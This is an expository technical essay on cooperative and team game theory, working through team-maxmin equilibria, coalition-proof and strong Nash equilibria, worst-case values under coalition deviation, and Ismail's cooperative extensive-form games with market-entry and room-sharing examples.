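The gap disappears if the members can pay each other, because then only their total matters. At p = 1/2 they expect a total of 3 against either column, which they can split into 1.5 each. Since they are maximising a single number, the minimax theorem applies again. The largest total the members can guarantee is called the worth of the coalition.

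### Teams that can't talk during play

The members of a team all receive the same payoff, so they have nothing to divide, but each must act without knowing what the others know or do. Von Stengel and Koller introduced the team-maxmin equilibrium for such games in 1997. In this equilibrium, the teammates choose independent strategies that maximise the lowest expected payoff the team could receive against any adversary strategy.

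*Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2017) gives a family of examples. In the smallest, the adversary hides a coin, and two teammates each guess which side is up. The team gets 1 if both guess right and 0 otherwise.

```
Adversary
 ├─ heads ─── Teammate 1*
 │             ├─ heads ─── Teammate 2**
 │             │             ├─ heads ── 1
 │             │             └─ tails ── 0
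 │             └─ tails ─── Teammate 2**
 │                           ├─ heads ── 0
 │                           └─ tails ── 0
 └─ tails ─── Teammate 1*
               ├─ heads ─── Teammate 2**
               │             ├─ heads ── 0
               │             └─ tails ── 0
               └─ tails ─── Teammate 2**
                             ├─ heads ── 0
                             └─ tails ── 1
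```

The nodes marked with one star form one information set, and those marked with two stars form another. If the teammates guess heads with probabilities p and q, the team's expected payoff is pq when the coin shows heads and (1 − p)(1 − q) when it shows tails. Their product is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller payoff is at most 1/4. The teammates reach 1/4 if each guesses heads with probability 1/2.

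If they can meet beforehand, they can toss one coin together and both guess the side it shows, which makes them right half the time. The adversary may know of this plan but must not see the toss. *Computing Ex Ante Coordinated Team-Maxmin Equilibria in Zero-Sum Multiplayer Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, An and Černý, 2020) states this assumption explicitly.

Celli and Gatti also add a "spy", a teammate who sees the hidden coin but has no choice to make. The spy helps only if the team can communicate during play, and then the team always wins.

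| What the teammates can do | Guaranteed payoff | Finding the best strategy in general |
|---|---|---|
| Act independently | 1/4 | NP-hard |
| Agree on a random plan before play | 1/2 | NP-hard |
| Also communicate during play, with a spy | 1 | Polynomial time |

A shared plan can also hide information from a listening adversary. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which chance draws 0 or 1 and shows it to one teammate, who then publicly announces 0 or 1. The other teammate and the adversary both guess the number, and the team wins only if the teammate is right and the adversary is wrong. Without a shared plan, the adversary can learn whatever the teammate learns from the announcement, and the team can guarantee winning only a quarter of the time. If the teammates can plan together, they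 toss a coin beforehand to decide whether the announcement will be true or reversed. The teammate then always guesses right, while the adversary learns nothing, so the team wins half the time.

Planning together can help much more. In the matching game with ten options instead of two, the team wins one time in a hundred if its members act independently and one time in ten with a shared plan. Such games seem unusual, though. According to *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016), correlation raised the team's payoff by only about 15% in randomly generated three-player games with many actions. It mattered more in games that model price competition between firms.

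With a single adversary, a team-maxmin equilibrium is also the Nash equilibrium that is best for the team. As *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) points out, its value is unique, so the team doesn't face the usual problem of choosing among equilibria with different payoffs. Other Nash equilibria can be far worse for the team. In the coin game, suppose both teammates always guess heads and the adversary always hides the coin tails up. The team gets 0, but neither teammate can improve the result alone, because both have to be right. If both switched to tails, they would win every time.

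### Computing the team's strategy

When teammates act independently, the team's payoff contains products of their probabilities, such as pq, so the problem isn't convex. Farina, Celli and colleagues (2021), in *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies*, explain that sharing a random plan makes it convex. The team then chooses one probability distribution over joint plans, and its payoff is linear in those probabilities. But the number of joint plans can grow exponentially with the size of the game tree, and the problem remains NP-hard. Zhang and colleagues observe that such a team resembles a single player with imperfect recall.

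Farina and colleagues searched for plans in which one team member randomises while the other follows a fixed strategy, and often found that a handful was enough to reach the best possible payoff. On standard test games, including small versions of poker, their algorithm was about a thousand times faster than earlier ones.

Carminati and colleagues convert the game into an equivalent one with perfect recall, which standard methods can solve. The new game can be exponentially larger, depending on how much private information the teammates can't share.

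Accepting any Nash equilibrium, good or bad, does not make a team's computation easy when each side has at least two players. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* that finding even an approximate equilibrium is then as hard as finding one in a game with arbitrary payoffs.

### Strong Nash and coalition-proof equilibrium

The bad equilibrium of the coin game is a Nash equilibrium because Nash's definition only requires that no player can gain by deviating alone. In 1959, Robert Aumann proposed a stricter condition called strong Nash equilibrium. A strategy profile meets it if no coalition of any size can jointly change its strategies so that every member gets a strictly higher payoff while everyone else's strategies stay fixed.

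This test is often too strict for any profile to pass. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, at least one player gains by defecting from any profile except mutual defection. From mutual defection, both players gain by switching to cooperation, which raises each payoff from 1 to 3. More generally, Kapron and Samieefar (2024) note in *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* that all the players together also form a coalition, so a strong Nash equilibrium can't leave any way to make everyone better off, and many games have no Nash equilibrium like that. One response is to limit the size of coalitions, since large groups are hard to organise, but this doesn't help in a game with two players.

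In 1987, Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston proposed coalition-proof equilibrium, which counts a joint deviation only if it is self-enforcing. The deviation must itself be coalition-proof in the smaller game that the deviators play among themselves while the outsiders' strategies stay fixed. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is coalition-proof because, although both players would gain by switching to cooperation together, each would then want to defect again.

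With three players, even a coalition-proof equilibrium may not exist. Change the naming game so that the two players who name each other split the $3 unequally:

| Players who name each other | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 and 2** | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| **2 and 3** | −3 | 2 | 1 |
| **3 and 1** | 1 | −3 | 2 |

Suppose players 1 and 2 name each other. Player 2 would rather be paired with player 3, and player 3 would rather be paired with anyone than pay $3. Players 2 and 3 both gain if they name each other instead. This deviation is self-enforcing because neither then wants to change, given that player 1 still names player 2. The other two pairs are unstable for the same reason. If no two players name each other, some player can gain by naming a player who has named them.

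Randomising does not help. Apart from equilibria in which two players are certain to name each other, the only Nash equilibrium has each player name their preferred partner with probability 2/3. Each player's expected payoff is then 0, and any two players can do better by naming each other. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) shows that some three-player games have no coalition-proof equilibrium even if the players can correlate their strategies.

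With the original equal split, by contrast, any pair forms a strong Nash equilibrium, because neither partner can get more than $1.50. No pair is stable if players can pay each other. Player 3 could then offer player 2 $2 of the $3 to change partners, player 1 could make a similar offer to player 3, and the bidding could continue indefinitely.

It isn't clear that player 2 should accept the better offer in the unequal game. Once players 2 and 3 have formed a coalition, player 3 would gain by switching to player 1, which would leave player 2 with −3 instead of the original 1. Coalition-proofness doesn't account for this risk because it allows further deviations only by players already in the deviating coalition. Ismail quotes Debraj Ray and Rajiv Vohra, who acknowledged the same restriction in their theory of binding agreements and called a more general treatment "far from trivial".

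### Worst-case values when coalitions can deviate

A player can also accept that coalitions may break an agreement and ask how bad that would be. The worst-case value of a profile x then becomes

vᵢ(x) = min { uᵢ(x), inf over S and x′ of uᵢ(x′, x₋S) },

where S ranges over all coalitions that exclude player i, and x′ over the joint strategies that would give every member of S strictly more than x does. Everyone outside S keeps to the profile. Player i therefore considers one deviating coalition at a time and assumes that nobody responds to it.

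Suppose players 1 and 2 name each other in the unequal game, and consider only pure strategies. Player 1 receives 2 but has a value of −3, because players 2 and 3 would both gain by pairing up. Player 2 receives 1 and has a value of 1, because player 1 would lose by switching to player 3. Player 3 already receives −3, so the values are (−3, 1, −3). The other two pairs give (−3, −3, 1) and (1, −3, −3). If no two players name each other, all three values are −3.

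All three pairs therefore pass the Pareto test, so the worst-case criterion has solutions where coalition-proofness has none. Oddly, the partner with the smaller share is both the safe one and the one who could gain by breaking the agreement.

### A game with an empty core

In *One for all, all for one*, Ismail (2020) works out the coalitional version for games that specify only the worth of each coalition, not the strategies behind it. In his example, players 1, 2 and 3 are worth 35, 30 and 25 alone. Players 1 and 2 together are worth 90, players 1 and 3 are worth 80, and players 2 and 3 are worth 70. All three together are worth 110.

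The core is the set of ways to divide the 110 that no coalition can improve on by leaving. Here it is empty, because the three pairs would need at least 90, 80 and 70, which add up to 240. Each player belongs to two pairs, so this total counts each player's share twice. The three players together would therefore need at least 120, which is more than the 110 available.

Write w(S) for the worth of coalition S, x(S) for what an allocation x gives its members in total, and R for the players who remain when S leaves. A coalition has a reason to leave if x(S) is less than w(S). Ismail defines the worst-case value as

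Vᵢ(x) = min { xᵢ, min over S of [ xᵢ − (x(R) − w(R)) / |R| ] },

where S ranges over the coalitions that exclude player i and have a reason to leave. The players in R stay together and share their loss equally. They can't recruit anyone from S or make a counteroffer, and nobody looks ahead to further departures. Ismail mentions alternatives, such as counting only the deviations that are best for S or treating the division of w(R) as a new game.

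Player 1 can't have a value above 40. If player 1 receives more than 40, players 2 and 3 share less than 70 and have a reason to leave, which would reduce player 1 to 35. Player 2 can't have a value above 30. If player 2 receives more than 30, players 1 and 3 share less than 80 and have a reason to leave, which would reduce player 2 to 30. Player 3 can't have a value above 25, because any share above 20 gives players 1 and 2 a reason to leave, and player 3 would then get 25.

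An allocation reaches all three limits if player 1 receives exactly 40 and players 2 and 3 share the other 70, with at least 30 going to player 2 and at least 25 to player 3. These allocations are the worst-case solutions. The criterion doesn't determine how players 2 and 3 should split their 70 beyond those minimums.

The table compares one of them with two standard solutions. The Shapley value gives each player the average amount he or she adds when the players join in random order. The nucleolus minimizes the largest complaint of any coalition, then the next largest, and so on.

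| Solution | Payoffs | Worst-case values |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case criterion (one example) | 40, 40, 30 | 40, 30, 25 |
| Shapley value | 44.17, 36.67, 29.17 | 35, 30, 25 |
| Nucleolus | 46.67, 36.67, 26.67 | 35, 30, 25 |

Player 1 gives up about 4 or 7 compared with the other solutions but no longer has to fear that players 2 and 3 will leave. The allocation (40, 40, 30) is still unstable, partly because players 1 and 2 receive 80 together and could get 90 on their own. Player 1's guarantee of 40 holds only if player 1 turns down offers to form such a coalition.

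The solution is also sensitive to the total. If all three together are worth 111 instead of 110, Ismail's definition implies that the only solution is (41, 31, 39). This allocation has values of (41, 31, 25), because it gives players 1 and 3 the 80 they need to stay. An allocation such as (41, 40, 30) has values of only (41, 30, 25), so it fails the Pareto test. Compared with (40, 40, 30), the solution gives player 3 the largest gain in payoff but no extra security. Having only one solution contradicts Ismail's claim that, if the total is slightly more than 110, player 1 receives the extra amount and players 2 and 3 can still divide 70 in any of the same ways.

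### When the core is not empty

Ismail's main theorem about these games is that if the core is not empty, the worst-case solutions are exactly the allocations in the core. It is simple to show that every core allocation is a solution. No coalition has a reason to leave a core allocation, so the allocation's values equal its payoffs and add up to the worth of the coalition of all players. Values never exceed payoffs, so no other allocation's values can have a higher total, and none can dominate a core allocation.

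For the other direction, Ismail argues that the values of an allocation outside the core sum to less than the full worth, and that someone can receive the difference without lowering anyone else's value. This holds for three players. If the total worth in the example rises to 120, both the core and the worst-case criterion select only (50, 40, 30).

But the argument can fail with four players. Suppose players 1, 2 and 4 together are worth 6, and so are all four players. Any other coalition that contains at least two of players 2, 3 and 4 is worth 2, and the rest are worth nothing. In the core, player 3 gets 0, because the others can earn the full 6 without player 3. Players 2 and 4 must then get at least 2 each, because either of them could earn 2 in a coalition with player 3. So player 1 gets at most 2.

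In the allocation (3, 1, 1, 1), only players 1, 2 and 4 have a reason to leave. If they did, player 3 would lose the 1 he or she receives, so the values are (3, 1, 0, 1). An allocation that dominates this one must give player 1 at least 3, which leaves at most 3 for the others. Players 2 and 3 must get at least 2 between them, since otherwise they would leave and players 1 and 4 would have nothing to share. Players 3 and 4 must get at least 2 between them for the same reason. Players 2 and 4 must also get at least 1 each, so players 2, 3 and 4 must each get exactly 1, which is the original allocation. That allocation is therefore a worst-case solution that lies outside the core, even though the core isn't empty.

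A separate weakness is that sharing losses equally can leave a player with less than they could earn alone. In the game with worths of 35, 30 and 25, suppose the players agree on (60, 25, 25). Player 2 would leave to earn 30 alone, and players 1 and 3 would have 80 instead of the expected 85. Equal sharing takes 2.5 from each and leaves player 3 with 22.5, although player 3 could earn 25 alone. Ismail notes that his approach requires only that the remaining players divide what they are worth, so another rule could take their outside options into account.

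The rule does not affect the solution of that example, because the limits of 40, 30 and 25 come from cases where a pair leaves out only one player, who has nobody to share a loss with. In games with more players, a coalition may leave out several, and the solution may then depend on how they divide the loss.

### Assuming the worst about the response

In the α-core, a coalition is cautious and deviates only if it has a joint strategy that makes all its members better off whatever the outsiders do. Strong Nash equilibrium assumes instead that the outsiders don't react at all. Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Concurrent Games*, find it implausible that players who can cooperate would stand by while others deviate. They also describe the β-core, in which the outsiders choose a punishment and the deviators then make their best reply to it, and the γ-core, in which the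 outsiders split up and each makes an individual best reply.

The assumption about how outsiders respond to a deviation can reverse which outcomes count as stable. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is in the α-core, because a lone defector gets 1 instead of 3 if the other player also defects. Mutual defection is not in the α-core, because the two players can switch to cooperation together and there are no outsiders to stop them. But if the players move simultaneously, neither can see a defection in time to punish it. In a game tree, outsiders can respond only if they still have a move and have learned of the deviation.

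Gutierrez and colleagues study games that go on indefinitely, in which each player has a goal that is either met or not. They prove that the core under worst-case responses is never empty. The proof starts from any strategy profile. If some players with unmet goals can together guarantee all their goals, they switch to strategies that do so. Their success then no longer depends on anyone else, so each switch enlarges the group of players with guaranteed goals, and the process must stop.

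The proof depends on players having nothing more to gain once they reach their goals. In the naming game with unequal shares, player 2 gets $1 by pairing with player 1 but can secure $2 by pairing with player 3, whatever player 1 does. In each of the other pairs, one player can likewise secure more by pairing with the player left out, so the game's α-core is empty.

Assuming worst-case responses can also mean counting empty threats. In the entry game, the outcome in which the entrant stays out is in the α-core, since the incumbent might fight. To address this, Gutierrez and colleagues define a stronger core in which outsiders can punish a coalition only if everyone whose goal was met before the deviation still has it met afterwards. They prove that this core is never empty with two or three players. Their restriction on punishment resembles Ismail's assumption that players don't harm themselves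 to harm others, but it applies to the response instead of the deviation.

### Minimising the gain from deviating

Liu and colleagues accept that some coalition may always have a reason to deviate and try to make that reason as weak as possible. They choose a joint strategy π, which may be correlated, to minimise

max over S and a′ of (1/|S|) Σ E[ uᵢ(a′, a₋S) − uᵢ(a) ],

where the sum covers the members of S, a is a combination of actions drawn from π, and a′ is a joint action by S. The expression is the largest average gain that any coalition can obtain. It always has a minimum, so a solution always exists.

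Their illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used here divided by five. With the original payoffs, the gains are:

| Joint strategy | Gain for one deviator | Average gain for both together |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Both defect | 0 | 2 |
| A coin decides which one defects | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The coin gives the unique solution. A player who decides in advance to always defect gains 1 on half of the tosses, and if both players cooperate instead, their total rises from 5 to 6. Each player expects 2.5 from the coin, which is better than mutual defection but worse than mutual cooperation. Each toss leaves one player with 0, and that player would gain 1 by defecting after learning the result. The definition doesn't count this gain because it only includes gains expected before the players see their instructions.

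Liu and colleagues measure how much deviators gain, whereas a worst-case value measures the least that another player can be left with. A small temptation to deviate therefore doesn't guarantee a small loss for those who keep the agreement. The temptation can also be large even under the best joint strategy. In either version of the naming game, that strategy gives every player an expected payoff of 0, for example by choosing one of the three pairs at random, but any two players can raise their average payoff by $1.50 by naming each other.

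Averaging also assumes that the members of a coalition can pay each other, since otherwise a deviation with a high average gain could leave one of them worse off. Without such payments, the natural measure is the gain of the member who benefits least, but Liu and colleagues prove that even approximating the minimum of this gain is NP-hard, including in small games. Minimising the average gain is a linear program if the full payoff table is available, but it is NP-hard in games with many players and a compact description, even if only single players can deviate.

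The algorithm works well when each player's payoff depends on only a few other players and these dependencies form a nearly tree-like network. Its running time grows exponentially with the network's distance from a tree.

We can apply the method to a game tree by treating complete plans as actions. Coalitions must then choose their deviations before the first move, so the calculation leaves out any coalition that forms during play.

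## Coalitions that form and deviate at each information set

In a game tree, players can form a coalition after another player has made an irreversible move, and members can leave a coalition after a partner has acted. Both possibilities matter in a market entry game by Ismail. Firm 1 enters either a small country, where Firm 2 leads the market and Firm 3 follows, or a large country, where Firm 4 has a monopoly. The local firms also benefit from entry because they gain access to Firm 1's home market in return. Payoffs are listed in order of firm number.

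```
Firm 1
 ├─ small market ─── Firm 2
 │                    ├─ fight ─── Firm 3
 │                    │             ├─ fight ───────── (0, 60, 40, 0)
 │                    │             └─ accommodate ─── (10, 30, 60, 0)
 │                    └─ accommodate ───────────────── (30, 40, 30, 0)
 └─ large market ─── Firm 4
                      ├─ fight ─────────────────────── (20, 0, 0, 100)
                      └─ accommodate ───────────────── (25, 0, 0, 95)
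```

If every firm acts alone, Firm 3 would respond to a fight by accommodating, so Firm 2 accommodates. Firm 4 would fight, and Firm 1 enters the small market. This is the subgame-perfect equilibrium, with payoffs of (30, 40, 30, 0).

But once Firm 1 has entered the small market, Firms 2 and 3 would both gain by fighting together, which gives them 60 and 40 instead of 40 and 30. If they announced this plan in advance, Firm 1 would go to the large market and they would get nothing. The plan is also weak because, after Firm 2 has fought, Firm 3 can get 60 instead of 40 by accommodating, which leaves Firm 2 with 30.

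### Cooperative extensive-form games

Ismail adds coalitions to an ordinary game tree. The resulting cooperative extensive-form game specifies which coalitions are feasible and gives each one a utility function over the ends of the tree. Players who form a coalition become its agents and choose their actions to maximise its utility. Each player decides whether to join based on their own payoff.

A coalition's utility might be the sum of its members' payoffs or the smallest of them. Two partners prefer payoffs of 2 and 6 to payoffs of 3 and 3 if they maximise the sum, but prefer 3 and 3 if they maximise the smallest payoff. Utilities can also depend on which other coalitions have formed, so the model can include the cost of making an agreement or the effect of a merger on a competitor. If no coalition of two or more players is feasible, the game is an ordinary extensive-form game.

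When players form a coalition, their information sets merge, so each member knows whatever the others know. This makes a coalition more powerful than the teams in the previous section that could plan together but not communicate during play.

At each decision point, Ismail also considers parallel games, which are copies of the remaining game in which the player about to move has joined a coalition with some of the later movers. If Firm 1 joins Firm 2, the tree stays the same but there are three players: the coalition, Firm 3 and Firm 4. A cooperative equilibrium system specifies what everyone does and which coalitions form, in the game itself and in all of its subgames and parallel games.

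### The algorithm and its credibility test

With perfect information, Ismail's algorithm works backwards from the ends of the tree:

1. At a last decision point, the mover chooses the action with the highest payoff.
2. At an earlier decision point, find the mover's best action without a partner, given the solutions for the later parts of the tree. Those solutions may include coalitions among later movers.
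3. Use the same algorithm to solve every parallel game in which the mover has joined a coalition.
4. Arrange the outcomes of the parallel games from worst to best for the mover. Starting from the outcome without a partner, go up the list and accept an outcome if every member of the mover's coalition strictly prefers it to the last one accepted.
5. The last accepted outcome is the solution at this decision point.

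Step 4 tests whether threats are credible. A possible partner who refuses to join must expect the last accepted outcome, which may involve the mover joining someone else. The mover can therefore threaten to form a different coalition, but only one that its members would want to form.

Ismail proves that every finite game with perfect information and no chance moves has a cooperative equilibrium system in pure strategies. Each parallel game has fewer players than the game it copies, and each smaller subgame has fewer decision points, so the algorithm eventually reaches games with one player and one decision. The algorithm can't cycle in step 4, because the list is finite and the mover's payoff rises with every acceptance.

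A second theorem extends this to games with hidden moves, where players may have to randomise. At an information set with several nodes, the mover's choice when acting alone must be part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the smallest subgame containing that set. Strong Nash and coalition-proof equilibria, by contrast, may not exist.

### Solving the market entry game

Ismail lets each coalition maximise the sum of its members' payoffs. After Firm 1 enters the small market, Firms 2 and 3 get a total of 100 if both fight, 90 if only Firm 2 fights and 70 if Firm 2 accommodates. Both prefer their shares of the 100 to what they would get separately, so they collude. Firm 1 would then get 0 in the small market, so if it has no partner, it enters the large one and gets 20.

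The next step is to see whether a partner would help Firm 1:

| Firm 1's partner | Outcome | Do both partners gain? |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 20, 0, 0, 100 | Starting point |
| **Firm 4** | 20, 0, 0, 100 or 25, 0, 0, 95 | No, Firm 4 never gains |
| **Firm 2** | 30, 40, 30, 0 | Yes |

Firms 1 and 2 do best together if Firm 1 enters the small market and Firm 2 accommodates. Firm 2 accepts 40, although colluding with Firm 3 would give it 60, because otherwise Firm 1 would enter the large market and Firm 2 would get nothing. Firm 1 gets 30, its highest payoff in the tree, so no larger coalition can give it more. The outcome is the same as in the subgame-perfect equilibrium, but it now depends on an agreement between Firms 1 and 2.

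Ismail's rules equally allow Firm 3 to be the partner. If Firm 3 joins Firm 1, it accommodates after a fight, because that gives the two of them 70 instead of 40. Firm 2 then has nobody to collude with, so it accommodates. Firms 1 and 3 get 30 each, compared with 20 and 0 if Firm 1 enters the large market. The algorithm breaks such ties arbitrarily, so it predicts the outcome but not which coalition forms.

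Ismail changes the payoffs so that Firm 2 gets 50 instead of 0 if Firm 1 enters the large market and Firm 4 fights. Firm 2 would then no longer join Firm 1 for 40. Ismail concludes that Firm 1 enters the large market, with payoffs of (20, 50, 0, 100), even though the subgame-perfect equilibrium hasn't changed. But Firm 3 would still get nothing in that case, so it would accept the coalition with Firm 1, and the outcome would again be (30, 40, 30, 0). Ismail's conclusion follows only if Firms 1 and 3 can't form a coalition.

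In his other variation, the payoffs are as in the original tree, except that they are (60, 0, 0, 70) if Firm 4 accommodates. Firm 4 still prefers to fight and get 100 if Firm 1 is sure to enter the large market. But Firm 1 can now credibly turn to Firm 2, which would leave Firm 4 with 0, so Firm 4 agrees to accommodate. Firm 4 would refuse if Firm 1 couldn't form a coalition with Firm 2 or Firm 3, so the possibility of those coalitions determines the outcome even though neither forms.

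Payments between firms can change the outcome again. If Firm 2 has 100 in cash, it can pay 31 to Firm 1 to enter the small market. Firm 1 then has 61 instead of 60, and Firm 2 nets 9 instead of nothing. This works in Ismail's example because Firm 4 has no cash. If firms could pay out of their later profits, Firm 4 could outbid Firm 2, since it could offer up to 70 and Firm 2 only 40.

Collusion among later movers can also help the first mover. Ismail considers a firm that chooses its output before two competitors choose theirs. In his example, the leader earns about 83 and the followers 28 each if all three act alone. If the two followers collude, they restrict their output and earn 31 each, and the higher price raises the leader's profit to 125. A merger of all three firms that split the gains equally would give the leader only 120, so the leader prefers not to join.

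### What Firm 1 can guarantee

The coalitional worst-case value, applied to complete plans, gives a less comfortable picture of the market game. Considering only pure strategies, the values are:

| Plan | Payoffs | Worst-case values |
|---|---|---|
| **Small market, Firms 2 and 3 both plan to accommodate** | 30, 40, 30, 0 | 0, 40, 30, 0 |
| **Small market, Firm 2 fights, Firm 3 accommodates** | 10, 30, 60, 0 | 10, 0, 0, 0 |
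| **Small market, both fight** | 0, 60, 40, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| **Large market, Firm 4 fights** | 20, 0, 0, 100 | 20, 0, 0, 0 |

The subgame-perfect plan in the first row guarantees Firm 1 nothing, because Firms 2 and 3 would gain by fighting together. Entering the large market guarantees Firm 1 a payoff of 20, which is also its ordinary maximin value. Neither row's values dominate the other's, so both plans pass the Pareto test.

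The cooperative equilibrium system gives Firm 1 a payoff of 30 because it assumes that Firm 1's partner won't leave to collude with the other local firm. The worst-case value allows Firms 2 and 3 to collude whatever they have agreed with Firm 1. It also assumes that Firm 3 will keep its promise to Firm 2, even though Firm 3 would gain by breaking it. Firm 1's prospects therefore depend on which agreements are binding:

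| Who can make binding agreements | Firm 1's best choice | Firm 1's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody** | Small market, since Firm 3 would abandon the collusion | 30 |
| **Only Firms 2 and 3, with each other** | Large market | 20 |
| **Everyone, with Firm 1 able to sign first** | Small market, with Firm 2 or 3 as a partner | 30 |

A cautious Firm 1 would choose the large market if it didn't know which of these cases it was in.

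### Testing for maximin equilibrium at every information set

Ismail has only sketched how to combine maximin equilibrium with coalitions that form during play. An early version of his paper has one sentence on a maximin "coalitional" equilibrium, which would maximise every player's minimum utility under ["rational deviations at every information set"]. The 2023 version instead mentions an "optimin cooperative system", also without a formal definition or an existence theorem. No fuller published definition seems to exist, so the construction below is one possibility.

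Take a game with perfect information. Let b be a profile of behaviour strategies, and let uᵢ(b | h) be player i's expected payoff if play has reached decision point h and everyone follows b from there. Player i's worst-case value at h is

vᵢ(b | h) = min { uᵢ(b | h), inf over S and b′ of uᵢ(b′, b₋S | h) },

where S ranges over the coalitions that could deviate at h or later, and b′ over their joint deviations. The definition requires three choices:

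- **Who may join.** Every member of S must still have a move, and S can't include player i.
- **What counts as a gain.** Every member must get strictly more from h onwards than under b. If members could share their payoffs, a higher total would be enough.
- **Whether members can regroup.** In the simplest version, the deviators carry out their joint plan and everyone else keeps to b.

Requiring b to pass the Pareto test at every decision point, against every other profile for the rest of the tree, would leave some games without a solution. In a two-player game, a coalition that excludes one player contains only the other, so this requirement is the same as maximin equilibrium in every subgame, and no profile of the centipede game satisfies that.

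A solution always exists if players instead choose one move at a time. Starting from the last move, each mover picks the action with the highest worst-case value for them, with later choices held fixed. There are finitely many actions, so at least one is best. The comparison should use only the mover's value. At Firm 2's decision point, fighting has a worst-case value of 10 for Firm 1 and accommodating has a value of 0. A Pareto comparison that included Firm 1 would therefore fail to rule out fighting, although Firm 2 does better by accommodating and Firm 1 has no moves left.

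In the market game, Firms 2 and 3 plan to accommodate and Firm 4 plans to fight. Firm 1's worst-case value is then 0 in the small market and 20 in the large one, so it enters the large market. With only two players, this method gives the subgame-perfect equilibrium, because the other player has no profitable deviation from the later moves.

The answer changes if a deviation counts only when no member would want to abandon it at a later decision point. Firm 3 would abandon the collusion after Firm 2 had fought, so Firm 1 can ignore it, and the small market has a value of 30. In any finite game with perfect information and no ties in payoffs, this stricter rule gives the subgame-perfect equilibrium, because the last member to move will do what is individually best, the member before will anticipate this, and so on back to the first. Coalitions therefore matter only if their members can bind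 themselves to some extent.

It isn't known whether a solution always exists in games with hidden moves. Several players may then have to choose without seeing each other's actions, and a player's worst-case value can jump when a small change in strategy makes a coalition's deviation profitable. The usual fixed-point proof for Nash equilibrium doesn't cover such jumps. The definition would also need a rule for payoffs at an information set with several nodes. The rule could assign probabilities to the nodes or use the worst node.

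### Other ways to test coalitions during play

Ariel Rubinstein's strong perfect equilibrium (1980) applies to infinitely repeated games and requires that no coalition can gain by deviating jointly in any subgame. *The Subgame Perfect Core* (Chander and Wooders, 2016) defines a similar concept for general game trees, the subgame-perfect strong Nash equilibrium. The market game has no such equilibrium. Firm 2 has to accommodate, and Firm 3 has to accommodate if Firm 2 fights, since otherwise one of them would gain by deviating alone. But then both would gain by fighting together. This joint deviation rules out the equilibrium even though Firm 3 would rather accommodate once Firm 2 has fought.

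*Coalition-Stable Equilibria in Repeated Games* describes a concept that, like coalition-proof equilibrium, counts only self-enforcing deviations, but requires them to be self-enforcing in every subgame. By that standard, Firm 3's incentive to accommodate would rule out the collusion.

In the subgame-perfect core, Chander and Wooders's main concept, players can sign binding agreements about how to divide the total payoff at each terminal node. At every decision point, a coalition of players who still have a move can break away. It then acts as one player while the others act individually, and it gets its best subgame-perfect equilibrium payoff. A division of the largest total payoff is in the core if no coalition could gain by breaking away at any point on the path to that payoff.

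In their first example, player 1 can end the game with payoffs of (2, 1) or let player 2 choose between (4, 2) and (1, 3). The largest total is 6, at (4, 2). Acting alone, player 1 can guarantee 2. Player 2 can guarantee only 1 at the start, but 3 once player 1 has let the game continue. The core therefore contains every division of the 6 that gives player 2 between 3 and 4. Divisions that give player 2 at least 1 but less than 3 would be acceptable at the start, but player 2 would reject them when it was their turn to move.

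The market game has an empty subgame-perfect core. Firms 1 and 4 can get 120 by themselves, which is the largest total in the tree, so they would have to receive all of it. But Firm 2 would get 40 if everyone acted alone, so it would reject a division that left it with nothing. Chander and Wooders say that the subgame-perfect equilibrium remains the prediction when the core is empty.

Kimya's (2020) equilibrium coalitional behaviour comes from research on coalition formation, where a whole coalition can make a move and players share consistent expectations about what will follow. Ismail notes that when such a model can be written as a tree with perfect information, its solution generally coincides with backward induction.

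### Coalitions that cannot commit to the future

In *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, Ali and Liu (2026) criticise strong perfect equilibrium for letting deviators commit to long-term plans that aren't credible. In their perfect coalitional equilibrium, no coalition can gain by deviating after any history, given how play would then continue. A coalition can choose its members' current actions but can't commit them to later ones.

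Their main example has three people who decide every month which two of them will share a room:

| | With Ann | With Bella | With Carol | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann's payoff** | – | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Bella's payoff** | 2 | – | 3 | 1 |
| **Carol's payoff** | 3 | 2 | – | 1 |

If they decided only once, no pair would be stable, as in the naming game with unequal shares. For example, if Ann and Bella share, Bella and Carol would both gain by sharing with each other instead.

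In the repeated game, Ann and Bella can stay together if everyone expects that a month in which Bella and Carol share would lead to Ann and Carol sharing from then on. Bella would get 3 for one month and 1 afterwards, instead of 2 every month. If δ is the weight on all future months together, deviating doesn't pay when

3(1 − δ) + δ ≤ 2,

which means that δ is at least 1/2. The punishment is credible for the same reason. If Ann leaves Carol to share with Bella, then Bella and Carol share from the next month on and Ann ends up alone.

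Carol would still gain from the first deviation, but she can't carry it out without Bella. It is therefore enough to make one member of each possible coalition unwilling. In Ali and Liu (2026), in *On Conservative Stable Standard of Behavior and Perfect Coalitional Equilibrium*, this becomes a general condition for repeated games in which players choose actions simultaneously. A path of play is possible in equilibrium if and only if there is a punishment path for each player j such that, for any joint deviation by any coalition, some member j has

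Uⱼ(keep to the path) ≥ Uⱼ(deviate once, then follow j's punishment path).

The punishment paths must pass the same test.

Ali and Liu also show that these equilibrium paths form the largest standard of behaviour that prescribes the same set of paths after every history and meets a condition Joseph Greenberg proposed in 1989. Greenberg's coalitions deviate only if every continuation the standard allows would make every member better off. Caution here applies to the deviators, rather than to the players who keep the agreement, as in a maximin equilibrium.

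A coalition is harder to deter when its members' interests are more similar. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019), an earlier version of Ali and Liu's paper, finds that with patient players, only a coalition whose members have completely aligned preferences can withstand such punishments. Grim trigger fails in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma because, once the punishment has begun, both players would gain by cooperating for a round, and neither would suffer for it later.

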